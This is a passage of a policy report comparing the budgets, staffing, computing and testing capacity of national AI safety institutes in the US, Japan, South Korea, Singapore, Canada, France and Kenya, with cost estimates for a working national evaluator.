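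A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre as concerns about national security grew. Senator Budd, a Republican, cited that article in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He described reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and asked them to let it publish as far as possible. He argued that published results help outside researchers, and that the centre's work on Chinese models has helped American businesses avoid insecure ones.

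The halt was partial. The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Wall Street Journal's report. The centre released both a summary and a full 21-page report. The administration may have exempted Chinese models, approved this report individually or temporarily relaxed the order.

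In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. In late November, more than four months after its release, GLM-5.2 was still the latest assessment featured on the centre's home page. A general exemption for Chinese models would not explain this. The evidence best fits a halt with at least one exception. Such a halt conflicts with NIST's budget request, which sets a target of eight published reports on leading models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it.

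Fall resigned after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation of his resignation to 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 report came out. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

On 12 October Reuters relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This request may be part of the same plan. The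 White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The change could also make the centre less useful to other countries' institutes, because they can learn only from results that it publishes or shares.

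### Proposals for more money and authority

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law, so that an administration could not simply abolish it, and would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Science Committee backed the bill unanimously in late June, with authorised funding of $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million over six years. Even before the October increase, the UK institute's planned budget for the four years from April 2026 was £240 million (about $320 million), more than two and a half times as much.

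Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. Accounts differ on why the bill does not provide it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Transformer says this rule blocked larger amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. FedScoop reports that Obernolte did offer an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

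Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (2026) had already proposed a larger role for the centre in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of 2 June. Transformer reports that the draft would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors, and the leading AI companies would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats object to how far it would override state laws, so its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

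At least some increase in the centre's resources has wide support. Kratsios told the July hearing that the centre would benefit from more resources, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. IFP estimates that a limited centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It points out that the administration could act without waiting for Congress by redirecting existing NIST funds, drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, borrowing staff from other agencies or having those agencies pay the centre for tests.

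Redirecting NIST's own money to the centre looks affordable. NIST had $843.9 million for its laboratory programmes in fiscal 2026, excluding projects that Congress had earmarked. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $27 million would take 2% of that. But the 2027 request would cut most of the other programmes, so their managers would have good reason to resist the transfer.

Transformer argues that even matching the UK institute's budget might change little, because no company or federal agency has to act on the centre's findings. Its main example is the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. The decision nevertheless came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business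 leaders, and the tests appear to have had little influence on it.

The US centre cannot compel companies to act, which is a good reason to doubt that money alone would give it influence. The UK institute cannot compel them either, yet Transformer credits it with more influence across government. Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published weaknesses that the UK institute found in their models, but none found by the US centre. The UK institute's larger staff and closer ties to ministers and security agencies may explain the difference. More money could therefore help the US centre find more problems, even if someone else decides what to do about them.

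Some lawmakers would rather move the centre out of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. That purpose can conflict with a finding that a profitable model is dangerous. People familiar with the talks told Transformer that some members had considered the Departments of Energy, War or State instead. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, so a move there could also ease the centre's shortage of machines. H.R. 9363 provides only for a study of the centre's place within Commerce, its authority and its funding. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) requires the commerce secretary to send Congress the results within 30 days, but only if the secretary conducts the study.

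## Official records: Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's institute had 31 people in April 2026, some of whom also worked for other organisations, and had only started planning a dedicated testing facility. The prime minister wants 200 staff, but the government's timetable only goes up to 100. The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff because of a one-off ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million). The South Korean and Singaporean institutes have no confirmed budget or headcount.

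### Japan: staff

The most detailed official figures come from the Cabinet Office (内閣府) of Japan, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April for strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Cabinet Office counts 31 staff, including people who also hold posts at the institute's host body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), or at RIKEN, a national research laboratory. It does not say how many staff hold these shared posts or how many are technical. If ten of the 31 worked half-time for the institute, for example, it would have the equivalent of 26 full-time staff.

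Some senior staff also work for other organisations. The director, Akiko Murakami, works part-time and is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings. Satoshi Sekine, who presented the institute's main benchmark project in May 2026, belongs to both the institute and the National Institute of Informatics, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026), a news report on a meeting with the South Korean institute.

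| Date | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 30 | Actual |
| April 2026 | 31, including shared posts | Actual |
| Financial year 2026 (to March 2027) | 60 | Planned |
| Financial year 2028 (to March 2029) | 100 | Planned |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's target |

The push to expand began in December 2025 with a draft government plan to double the staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. On 19 December Prime Minister Takaichi went further, telling the ministers for AI and the economy to bring in people from every ministry, from industry and from universities, with the aim of building a 200-person institute like Britain's. Less than four months later, the headcount had hardly changed.

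Takaichi's target refers to total staff. The Cabinet Office puts the UK institute at more than 200 people in September 2025, of whom 90 were specialists. This would explain how the UK institute can have both about 100 technical staff and sizeable policy and operations teams. With the same mix, a Japanese institute of 200 would have about 90 specialists. The Cabinet Office also puts the US centre's staff at about 30, based on 2024 information, which is consistent with the estimate from the centre's budget.

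Part of Japan's increase is to come from civil servants on loan. From mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office asked ministries to send people for one or two years, starting between April and about July. It was still arranging the 13 posts when it wrote the plan:

| Work | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as health and finance, data quality, certification | 5 |
| Management, accounts, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
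| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Liaison with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people develop and use AI | 1 |

Only the three security posts are closely related to testing models for dangerous abilities, and even those may involve more coordination than engineering. The Cabinet Office expected mid-ranking officials to fill the posts. Secondees could free researchers from paperwork, but the institute would have to recruit most of its testers itself. It was already hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers.

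If all 13 secondees arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and need another 16 to reach 60. Growing from 60 to 100 over the following two years would take a net gain of 20 people a year. At that pace it would reach 200 in about March 2034.

Pay could slow hiring. On the day of Takaichi's instruction, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed letting the institute hire Japanese and foreign specialists at salaries above those of national civil servants. The committee also set a first goal of 60 staff, which the Cabinet Office's timetable follows.

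There is no confirmed headcount after April, so it is unclear how many of the planned posts the institute has filled. Its activity increased. It signed a cooperation memorandum with OpenAI in May 2026, after signing one with Anthropic the previous October. On 6 October it published a new version of its plan for trials with industry, with education and geographic AI as priorities alongside health care and robotics. But partner organisations and contractors do much of the institute's work, so it can produce more without employing more people.

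Just under 500 people took part in the May event on the benchmark project, in person or online. They included people from companies, outside researchers and members of the public, so the attendance figure can't be used as a staff count either.

### Japan: budget

Japan's financial year runs from April to March. The government passes an initial budget and often adds a supplementary one. The institute's largest sum came from a supplementary budget, while the initial budgets mostly give totals for much broader programmes. The table converts yen at ¥150 to the dollar, the rate implied by the Cabinet Office's April plan.

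| Budget | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 supplementary | ¥380m ($2.5m) | The institute |
| 2025 initial | ¥600m ($4m) | AI safety as a whole |
| 2025 supplementary | ¥8.8bn ($59m) | Strengthening the institute, including outside work |
| 2026 initial | ¥1.1bn ($7.3m) | AI governance as a whole |
| 2027 request | ¥100.9bn ($672m) | Adoption of specialised AI, including some safety evaluation |

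The 2025 total comes from the Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, which describes the institute as the central body for this work but gives it no separate amount. The 2026 total comes from the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. About ¥800 million of it is for the education and science ministry's research on making generative models more transparent and reliable, and about ¥100 million is for research under Japan's AI law, leaving roughly ¥200 million for everything else under the heading. The total leaves out programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate. These could include a general grant to the IPA, so the institute may have other regular income.

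Ministers seem to have moved money for the institute from the 2026 budget to the 2025 supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office's 2026 budget request contained a new item, apparently worth ¥680 million, for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents. An item of that size would not fit into the roughly ¥200 million left in the final budget. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry (経済産業省) described a similar programme under the 2025 supplementary budget and said it was strengthening the institute earlier than planned.

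Japan's later supplementary budget of ¥8.8 billion put its institute's budget above that of its American counterpart, at least for a while. The Cabinet Office records this money in the same plan that calls the institute's budget and staff overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. It supports that claim by comparing the ¥380 million from 2024 with an initial £100 million for Britain and $10 million for the United States. On those figures, Japan had about a quarter of the American budget.

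The economy ministry's programme runs for 15 months, from January 2026 to March 2027. If the institute spent the whole ¥8.8 billion over that period, it would spend about ¥7 billion a year, which is more than four times the US centre's $10 million appropriation and nearly 60% of the UK institute's planned £60 million (at ¥200 to the pound).

Japan's institute would have about ¥227 million for each of its 31 staff, nearly four times the UK institute's planned budget of about £300,000 (¥60 million) for each of some 200 staff. This is far more than Japan's institute could spend on salaries, so most of the ¥8.8 billion has to go on equipment and outside work, or wait until the institute has grown.

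The official plans confirm that much of it is pass-through funding. The economy ministry's programme starts with money from the Cabinet Office, which the ministry passes to the IPA as a grant. The IPA then pays private companies to carry out surveys, build testing tools and prepare data. By the end, the programme should have produced at least:

- one guide to developing and using advanced AI systems such as agents
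- one tool for testing the risks particular to those systems
- three published datasets for training and evaluating AI
- one published evaluation program
- a scheme for certifying AI systems

Another part of the ¥8.8 billion pays the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

Some larger totals are easy to mistake for the institute's budget. A Cabinet Office paper from December 2025 lists strengthening the institute under a ¥24 billion heading for AI governance, which also covers online disinformation, safety rules for robots and help for Southeast Asian countries. The ¥8.8 billion is a little over a third of that total.

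The 2027 request is even less informative. The Cabinet Office's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), published in August, asks for ¥100.9 billion to promote AI designed for particular fields. This new programme includes safety and risk evaluation of high-performance AI, along with work such as systems for sharing data, but the request gives no separate amount for evaluation. The request would also raise spending on the government's AI strategy panel and related research from ¥91 million to ¥449 million. That money would cover an AI summit and investigations under the AI law as well, so it is not a budget for testing models either.

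The LDP committee called for steady operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry because a one-off sum is a poor basis for permanent jobs. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute, which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee through the IPA. Sharing responsibility would require a change in the law. As of April, the Cabinet Office planned to consider both proposals during the spring.

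### Japan: computing and ability to test

In its April plan, the Cabinet Office said the institute lacked the research resources and organisation to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, while other countries' institutes had dedicated test facilities and computing. It attributed this to a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only safety guides for companies. Nobody at the institute was checking models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

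Japan has considerable expertise outside the institute. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related bodies take part in the institute's work, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026). The five are the IPA, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the industrial science institute and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. But the Cabinet Office found that the institute could only use what these laboratories had already produced and did not direct their research. Counting their AI researchers as its staff would therefore greatly overstate what it can do.

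Japan's science ministry has about ¥17.7 billion in the 2026 budget for national high-performance computing, with no stated share for the institute. Britain, by contrast, has promised its institute priority access to public supercomputers. Japan's supplementary budget lists test facilities and computing among its purposes, but for testing leading models before release it provides only for a study to prepare for a dedicated facility.

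The Cabinet Office wants the institute to build an evaluation environment with help from the IPA and other partners, then use it to test whether people could misuse leading models. The institute would begin with language models and move on to agents and robots. Companies that have signed cooperation memoranda would supply new products for testing. The LDP committee wants developers around the world to ask the institute to test their models before release. The Anthropic memorandum is more modest and mainly covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing future technology.

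By October the Cabinet Office's criticism was partly out of date. Akinai refers to an evaluation in which the institute compared how well GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could develop code for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the institute must have tested it after the April assessment. The evaluation shows that the institute can now run some technical tests, but not how much of the work its own employees did.

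The institute is also preparing a broader set of tests called JAI-Trust, for generative AI used in Japan. Eight working groups cover bias, harm from conversations with AI, false information, problems specific to particular fields, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), data leaks, agents and security. Tests in Japanese could fill a gap for the Network. The group on agents matters more than the others for the most demanding agentic tests, but the institute's plans do not show how many engineers it has.

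### South Korea

The South Korean safety institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a much larger research organisation. There are no confirmed figures for the safety institute's annual budget, planned or actual staff, secondees or available computing. It is also unclear how the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has changed its funding and duties. These gaps do not mean that the safety institute is small.

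South Korea's 2024 pledge to fund research on synthetic content does not fill the gaps in the official records. The money may have gone to universities or companies, and it would not cover tests for hacking or biological risks in any case.

The best recent evidence about the institute's work comes from its first technical workshop with the Japanese institute, on 8 and 9 October 2026. The South Koreans presented their research on AI safety policy and their evaluations of models and complete AI systems. On the second day, they described red-teaming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. This suggests they have some practical experience of attacking models. The detailed worked example in the Japanese institute's red-teaming guide involves a text system that looks up documents to answer questions.

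Akinai reports that 30 researchers and engineers from the two institutes took part in the workshop. The total is not broken down by institute, and either may have sent only some of its technical staff. The institutes announced no joint project or timetable afterwards, so the workshop has not yet given either extra capacity.

### Singapore

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national AI safety institute. The institute has no confirmed annual budget, staff numbers, computing allocation or growth plan of its own. Even so, it has had a leading role in joint exercises since the Network's pilot in 2024.

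Using the centre's founding grant in place of the missing budget would be misleading, because the government set up the centre before making it the national institute. If a hypothetical university centre received S$30 million over five years and spent a third of it on testing AI, its testing budget would be S$2 million a year. Any later grant for AI testing would have to be added to that, unless it replaced part of the original money.

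Staff numbers also need care, because a list of everyone at the centre could overstate the number of testers and still miss some of the people the institute depends on. A professor may supervise one project for the institute while teaching and running a laboratory, and a doctoral student may write a useful test and leave a year later. Government officials who arrange the institute's international work might not be on the university's payroll.

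Japan's Cabinet Office describes Singapore, South Korea and Canada as relying on open-source tools and the research community to put AI safety into practice. It contrasts them with Britain and the United States, which it says build the ability to test models inside government. This description is one line in a plan for Japan's own institute, so it is weak evidence about what the other three can do. If it is right, their capacity depends heavily on how much time outside researchers can spare, and a count of each institute's employees would miss part of that capacity.

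## Official records: Canada, France and Kenya

Of these three countries, only Canada has a confirmed budget for its institute. The budget is C$50 million over five years, of which about C$4.6 million a year stays inside government. France has grouped four existing technical organisations under one name, and it is unclear whether the group has any money or posts of its own. Kenya has a seat in the Network but no confirmed money or staff to support it.

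### Canada: where the C$50 million goes

The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) calls this an initial budget. The institute is part of the innovation department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes how the institute's work is divided. An office in the department coordinates policy and deals with other countries. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit research funder, pays for studies that outside researchers propose. The National Research Council (NRC), a federal research organisation with its own laboratories, carries out projects that the government chooses.

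CIFAR gets C$27 million. Hemmadi (2024) reported the figure at the launch in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, and CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) confirms it. The rest of the funding has to cover both the department's office and the NRC's projects.

| Part of the institute | Five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR research programme | C$27m | C$5.4m |
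| ISED office and NRC projects together | C$23m | C$4.6m |
| Total | C$50m | C$10m |

C$4.6 million is about US$3.3 million at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, roughly the rate in November 2024. That is a third of the US centre's annual appropriation and 4% of the UK institute's planned budget for 2026/27.

It would pay for 23 people at an assumed all-in cost of C$200,000 each, with nothing left for computing, travel or contracts. If the NRC took half of the money, the department's office could afford 11 people at the same cost, and some of them would be policy staff. Neither the briefing note nor the institute's website breaks down the C$23 million or gives a headcount.

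ISED (2026) expects to have 137 full-time staff in 2026–27 for all its work on science, technology, research and commercialisation. That total covers the institute as well as programmes that fund university equipment and non-profit research, so the institute's office must have far fewer than 137 staff.

CIFAR receives the larger share and passes it on as grants. In 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each. Ten were one-off grants for risky ideas, and two were longer collaborations, one on AI-generated material in the courts and the other on AI models' bias against some dialects. The briefing note also mentions misinformation, models that reflect human values, and safety in real-world use. These are reasonable research subjects, but none would give the government a test for hacking or biological risks.

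The C$2.4 million is less than half of CIFAR's average annual share. Some of the rest may have gone to Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto), since Hemmadi reported that the C$27 million would help them hire staff scientists to work on safety. Those scientists would add to Canada's expertise without being government employees.

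Canada promised C$1 million to the much richer UK institute for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The payment goes through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. It gives Canada a part in a C$29 million programme but no extra testers.

The NRC's work is closer to testing. By the time of the briefing note it had started 13 projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute also claims "in-house expertise" on its website. Canada therefore has some testers, but their number is unknown.

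The institute's role in testing was unclear at first. In November 2024 a senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not yet decided which risks the institute would check for, or whether it would try to examine models before release. A few months later, Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* described the institute's role as funding research and informing policy, with no regulatory authority. The institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose, in July 2026.

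The 2024 money also has an end date. ISED's *2025–26 Departmental Plan* lists the programme that pays outside researchers as running until 2028–29, with Parliament voting the money each year. A manager hiring an experienced engineer for a permanent job would need some assurance of funding after that.

### Canada: the 2026 pledge

The government promised the institute C$50 million in its June 2026 AI strategy, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The money is meant to expand the institute's ability to track new risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy does not specify what period the funding covers or how it relates to the C$50 million from 2024.

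It is probably new money. The strategy says that Canada "will invest" the sum to expand the institute, and McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, counted it among more than C$200 million of new commitments to Canadian AI research bodies. But the strategy also includes some spending that the government had already announced, such as C$50 million for a job-search website from the 2025 budget. Until a budget document gives yearly amounts, the pledge could mean very different things:

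| Meaning of the June pledge | Institute's total per year | ISED office and NRC at their present 46% share |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 money again | C$10m | C$4.6m |
| New money over five years | C$20m | C$9.2m |
| New money over three years | C$26.7m | C$12.3m |

The totals in the last two rows apply only while both sums are being spent. The 46% share is also uncertain, because a government that wants more evaluations could keep most of the new money for its own engineers. If the new money covered five years and the government kept all of it, the amount for work inside government would rise to C$14.6 million a year.

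Computing is another constraint. The strategy describes Canada's own computing capacity as "nascent" and promises a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. Until then, institute staff who want to host a very large open-weight model will need time on existing public machines or rented ones. It is unclear how much of either the institute can use.

In September, the Canadian government committed C$150 million to work on safer AI by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). That is three times the institute's original five-year budget. The work may produce methods and people that the institute can use, but the money should not be counted as part of the institute's budget.

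In October Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security. According to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the partnership combines Canada's strengths in AI research with British expertise in testing and evaluation. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges, which could help Canadian engineers learn to run the harder tests, but they have not announced how many people would move or when.

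### France: four organisations and no new legal entity

The French government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. Two offices steer it on the prime minister's behalf: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which is part of the economy ministry. The members are:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
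- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, notes that the government brought ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN together in INESIA without creating a new legal structure. INESIA therefore cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, but Inria and LNE can because they are public establishments with their own legal personality. ANSSI and PEReN are state services whose staff work for the government.

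INESIA has no confirmed budget line and no confirmed number of dedicated posts. A group like this could still be funded if a ministry gave it a line in the state budget, or if one of the members held funds and created posts for the others. *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French government dossier from INESIA's first months, presents it as a way to give France the resources to create trust in AI. The dossier also calls INESIA a first in Europe, which is true only if Britain's institute, founded 14 months earlier, is excluded.

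National AI spending can't stand in for the missing figure. According to a report on the website Vie publique, the French state invested €1.1 billion in the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy. That phase was meant to spread AI through the economy, so the total can't be used to work out how many people test models.

LNE has the clearest record of testing. It says it has worked on measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations, roughly 100 a year, in language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). Its staff should know how to design a fair test, keep the test data private and work out the uncertainty of a result. But many of those systems presumably did one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or recognising objects, so testing them is limited preparation for testing agents.

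ANSSI is best placed of the four to write realistic hacking tasks and judge whether a result is alarming. Its specialists deal with real attackers, and many presumably already have the security clearances that new recruits to the UK institute can wait years for. Inria has machine-learning researchers who could build the scaffold and handle elicitation, and PEReN's engineers could help with the software and automated runs. Judging by these specialisms, a French agentic test of hacking ability would probably need ANSSI and Inria to work together, with LNE in charge of the measurement. If only one organisation could take part, Inria would be the most plausible choice for a general agentic test and ANSSI for one on hacking.

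None of INESIA's four member bodies specialises in dangerous pathogens. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, INESIA would have to find experts elsewhere in government or in universities, and would need a way to share secret material with them.

### Why borrowed experts are not free

A coordinating body with no budget can still draw on a great deal of knowledge. ANSSI and Inria already employed, trained and housed their analysts and researchers, so the French government only had to persuade the two organisations to spend some of their staff's time on INESIA. A new institute with a few million euros would take years to assemble a comparable range of people, if it could afford them at all.

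If a test occupies four of the host body's specialists for six weeks, it takes 24 weeks of work, or about half a year for one person. At C$200,000 a year, that would cost roughly C$100,000, before any payment for computing or access to models. An institute with its own budget could reimburse the host body; otherwise it has to ask the host to absorb the cost.

The loss of staff can matter more to the host than the loss of money. If the four specialists come from a team of ten, the team loses 40% of its staff for six weeks. LNE also tests products for paying customers, so unpaid work for INESIA takes up time it could sell. ANSSI has to respond to serious cyberattacks. A new model that is unusually good at hacking could cause a wave of them, and ANSSI's specialists would then be busiest when the government most wanted the model tested.

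Coordinators who rely on other managers' staff have trouble assembling them quickly, even when everyone is willing. A developer may offer access to a model only shortly before its release, and a joint exercise follows a common timetable. A director with employees can reassign them that day, but a coordinator has to negotiate with several managers who have each promised their staff's time to someone else. Japan's institute has a similar difficulty because it does not direct the national laboratories' research.

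Researchers in CIFAR's programme propose their own questions, so the Canadian government cannot simply tell a grant holder to drop a study of dialect bias and test a new model. The government does choose the NRC's projects, which makes the NRC the more useful partner when a test is urgent, even though CIFAR has the larger confirmed share of the budget.

However, the National Research Council of Canada (NRC) plans to cut its spending by C$95 million in 2026–27, rising to C$191 million in 2028–29, as part of a government-wide savings programme. It expects to lose about 510 full-time posts by then. The cut for 2028–29 alone is nearly four times the AI institute's original five-year budget. ISED expects to lose about 614 posts over the same period, a tenth of its planned staff for 2026–27. These totals do not show what will happen to AI safety staff, and the June pledge may protect them. But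 managers with fewer staff will probably be less willing to lend any without payment.

### Kenya: an envoy, a ministry and a strategy

Different officials are responsible for Kenya's seat in the Network and its AI strategy. Philip Thigo, the technology envoy, represented Kenya at the Network's launch, where it was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The OECD lists the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy as responsible for the strategy, and William Kabogo is the minister. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) lists Thigo and Kabogo separately among the speakers at a forum in Nairobi in early 2026.

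This division could slow any technical work. An envoy can agree to a joint exercise, but the ministry, another agency or a university would probably have to provide the engineers and money. There are no confirmed figures for the staff or funds that support Kenya's seat.

Consultation on Kenya's AI strategy began in April 2024 and lasted about a year. A draft for public comment, the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025), appeared in January 2025. According to the policy journal InterMEDIA, the ministry launched the final version on 27 March. The strategy runs to 2030.

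Safety is only one of the strategy's subjects. The International Science Council (2026) lists agriculture, health care and financial services as the main sectors, with an emphasis on local languages and data. According to the OECD's summary, the strategy calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms", along with impact assessments, standards for particular sectors, public participation and monitoring of its own progress. The phrase does not commit the government to testing models, because a safety mechanism could be a reporting form or a committee as well as a laboratory.

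The strategy also proposes an AI Task Force to oversee the work with universities, companies and civil society. In February 2026, almost a year after the launch, the International Science Council wrote that the timeline had not yet been set. The later proposal for an institute is more specific, but the policy containing it was still a draft in July 2026.

Kenya could start with simple automated tests before it has an institute, and local universities could help write questions in Swahili and other Kenyan languages. Agentic tests would need a larger team, and the government would first have to decide whether the envoy, the ministry or the proposed institute should employ that team.

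## Cost estimates: what a working national evaluator would need

Three American proposals put the cost of a national body that tests leading AI models for several kinds of dangerous ability at US$59–155 million a year. A limited version would cost about $26 million. A country spending $5–10 million could probably afford a team for one field, such as hacking, if it paid lower salaries than Washington does or gave up most other work.

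### How the Institute for Progress reached its figures

IFP sorted the jobs that the government had already given the US centre, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the centre, into four groups. It estimated the staff needed for each group and budgeted about $350,000 a year per employee. The table gives its costs for an "equipped" centre and the headcounts those costs would imply if they covered only staff.

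| Work | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run tests | $13.7m | 39 |
| Share findings, work on international standards and with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total (rounded) | $52.0m | 149 |

The $350,000 is an all-in cost. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the federal government's general pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 because NIST's internal spending is about 1.78 times its salary bill.

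The next step adds leaders and support staff, at roughly one for every six to ten technical employees. IFP then adds 10% to the personnel bill for other overhead. Contracts and grants cost another 10% of the resulting base, and computing costs 8% of it. The total is therefore the number of staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000 per employee. Working backwards from the published totals gives these budgets:

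| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 57 | About 185 |
| Personnel | $20.0m | $64.7m |
| Other overhead | $2.0m | $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2m | $7.1m |
| Computing | $1.8m | $5.7m |
| Total | $26m | $84m |

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. An equipped centre with 185 staff would have 36 leaders and support staff for the 149 people in the four groups, or about one for every four. At one for every six, the total would be about $79 million. IFP does describe its figure as "up to" $84 million.

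Congress allowed the US centre at most $10 million for 2026. At $350,000 per person, that would pay for 28 people and leave $200,000, which is too little for a real computing budget. Under IFP's ratios, the centre could instead employ 22 people and spend about $850,000 on contracts and $680,000 on computing. In the equipped version, the 8% share for computing comes to roughly $6 million a year.

### What the limited and equipped centres could do

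| Work | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of new models | Core tests for weapons, hacking, propaganda and backdoors | A much wider set, run more often |
| Foreign AI | Basic research | Detailed analysis, and help for intelligence agencies in choosing what to collect |
| Standards | Baseline standards and a small team at international bodies | Teams large enough to lead international work |
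| Industry | Two meetings a year and a contact point for joint research | Also standards for responding to AI incidents, and help in protecting companies' secrets |
| Reports of AI-enabled attacks | Minimal help in setting up a national centre for sharing them | Help in setting up that centre and analysing its reports |
| Outside research | No hackathons or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | A small team for both |

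The limited centre would still test for the most serious risks. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would roughly pay for it. The official staffing plan also supports IFP's headcount of 57, since adding 34 positions to about 30 existing staff would give the centre around 64 people.

Both versions depend on other agencies. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it leaves most testing of general abilities to companies. A country without nuclear weapons laboratories would have to buy some of that expertise or do without it, so the $26 million figure is not the cost of a self-sufficient evaluator elsewhere.

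### Weak points in the model

The staffing numbers come from conversations with members of leading testing organisations and from comparisons with peers such as the UK institute and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Those members know how long the work takes but may overestimate the need for it. The UK institute is large because ministers chose to give it around £60 million a year, so its size is good evidence of how many people a well-funded institute can use, but not of the minimum needed.

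IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to need, because testing a given model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The same test therefore takes a larger share of a small country's budget.

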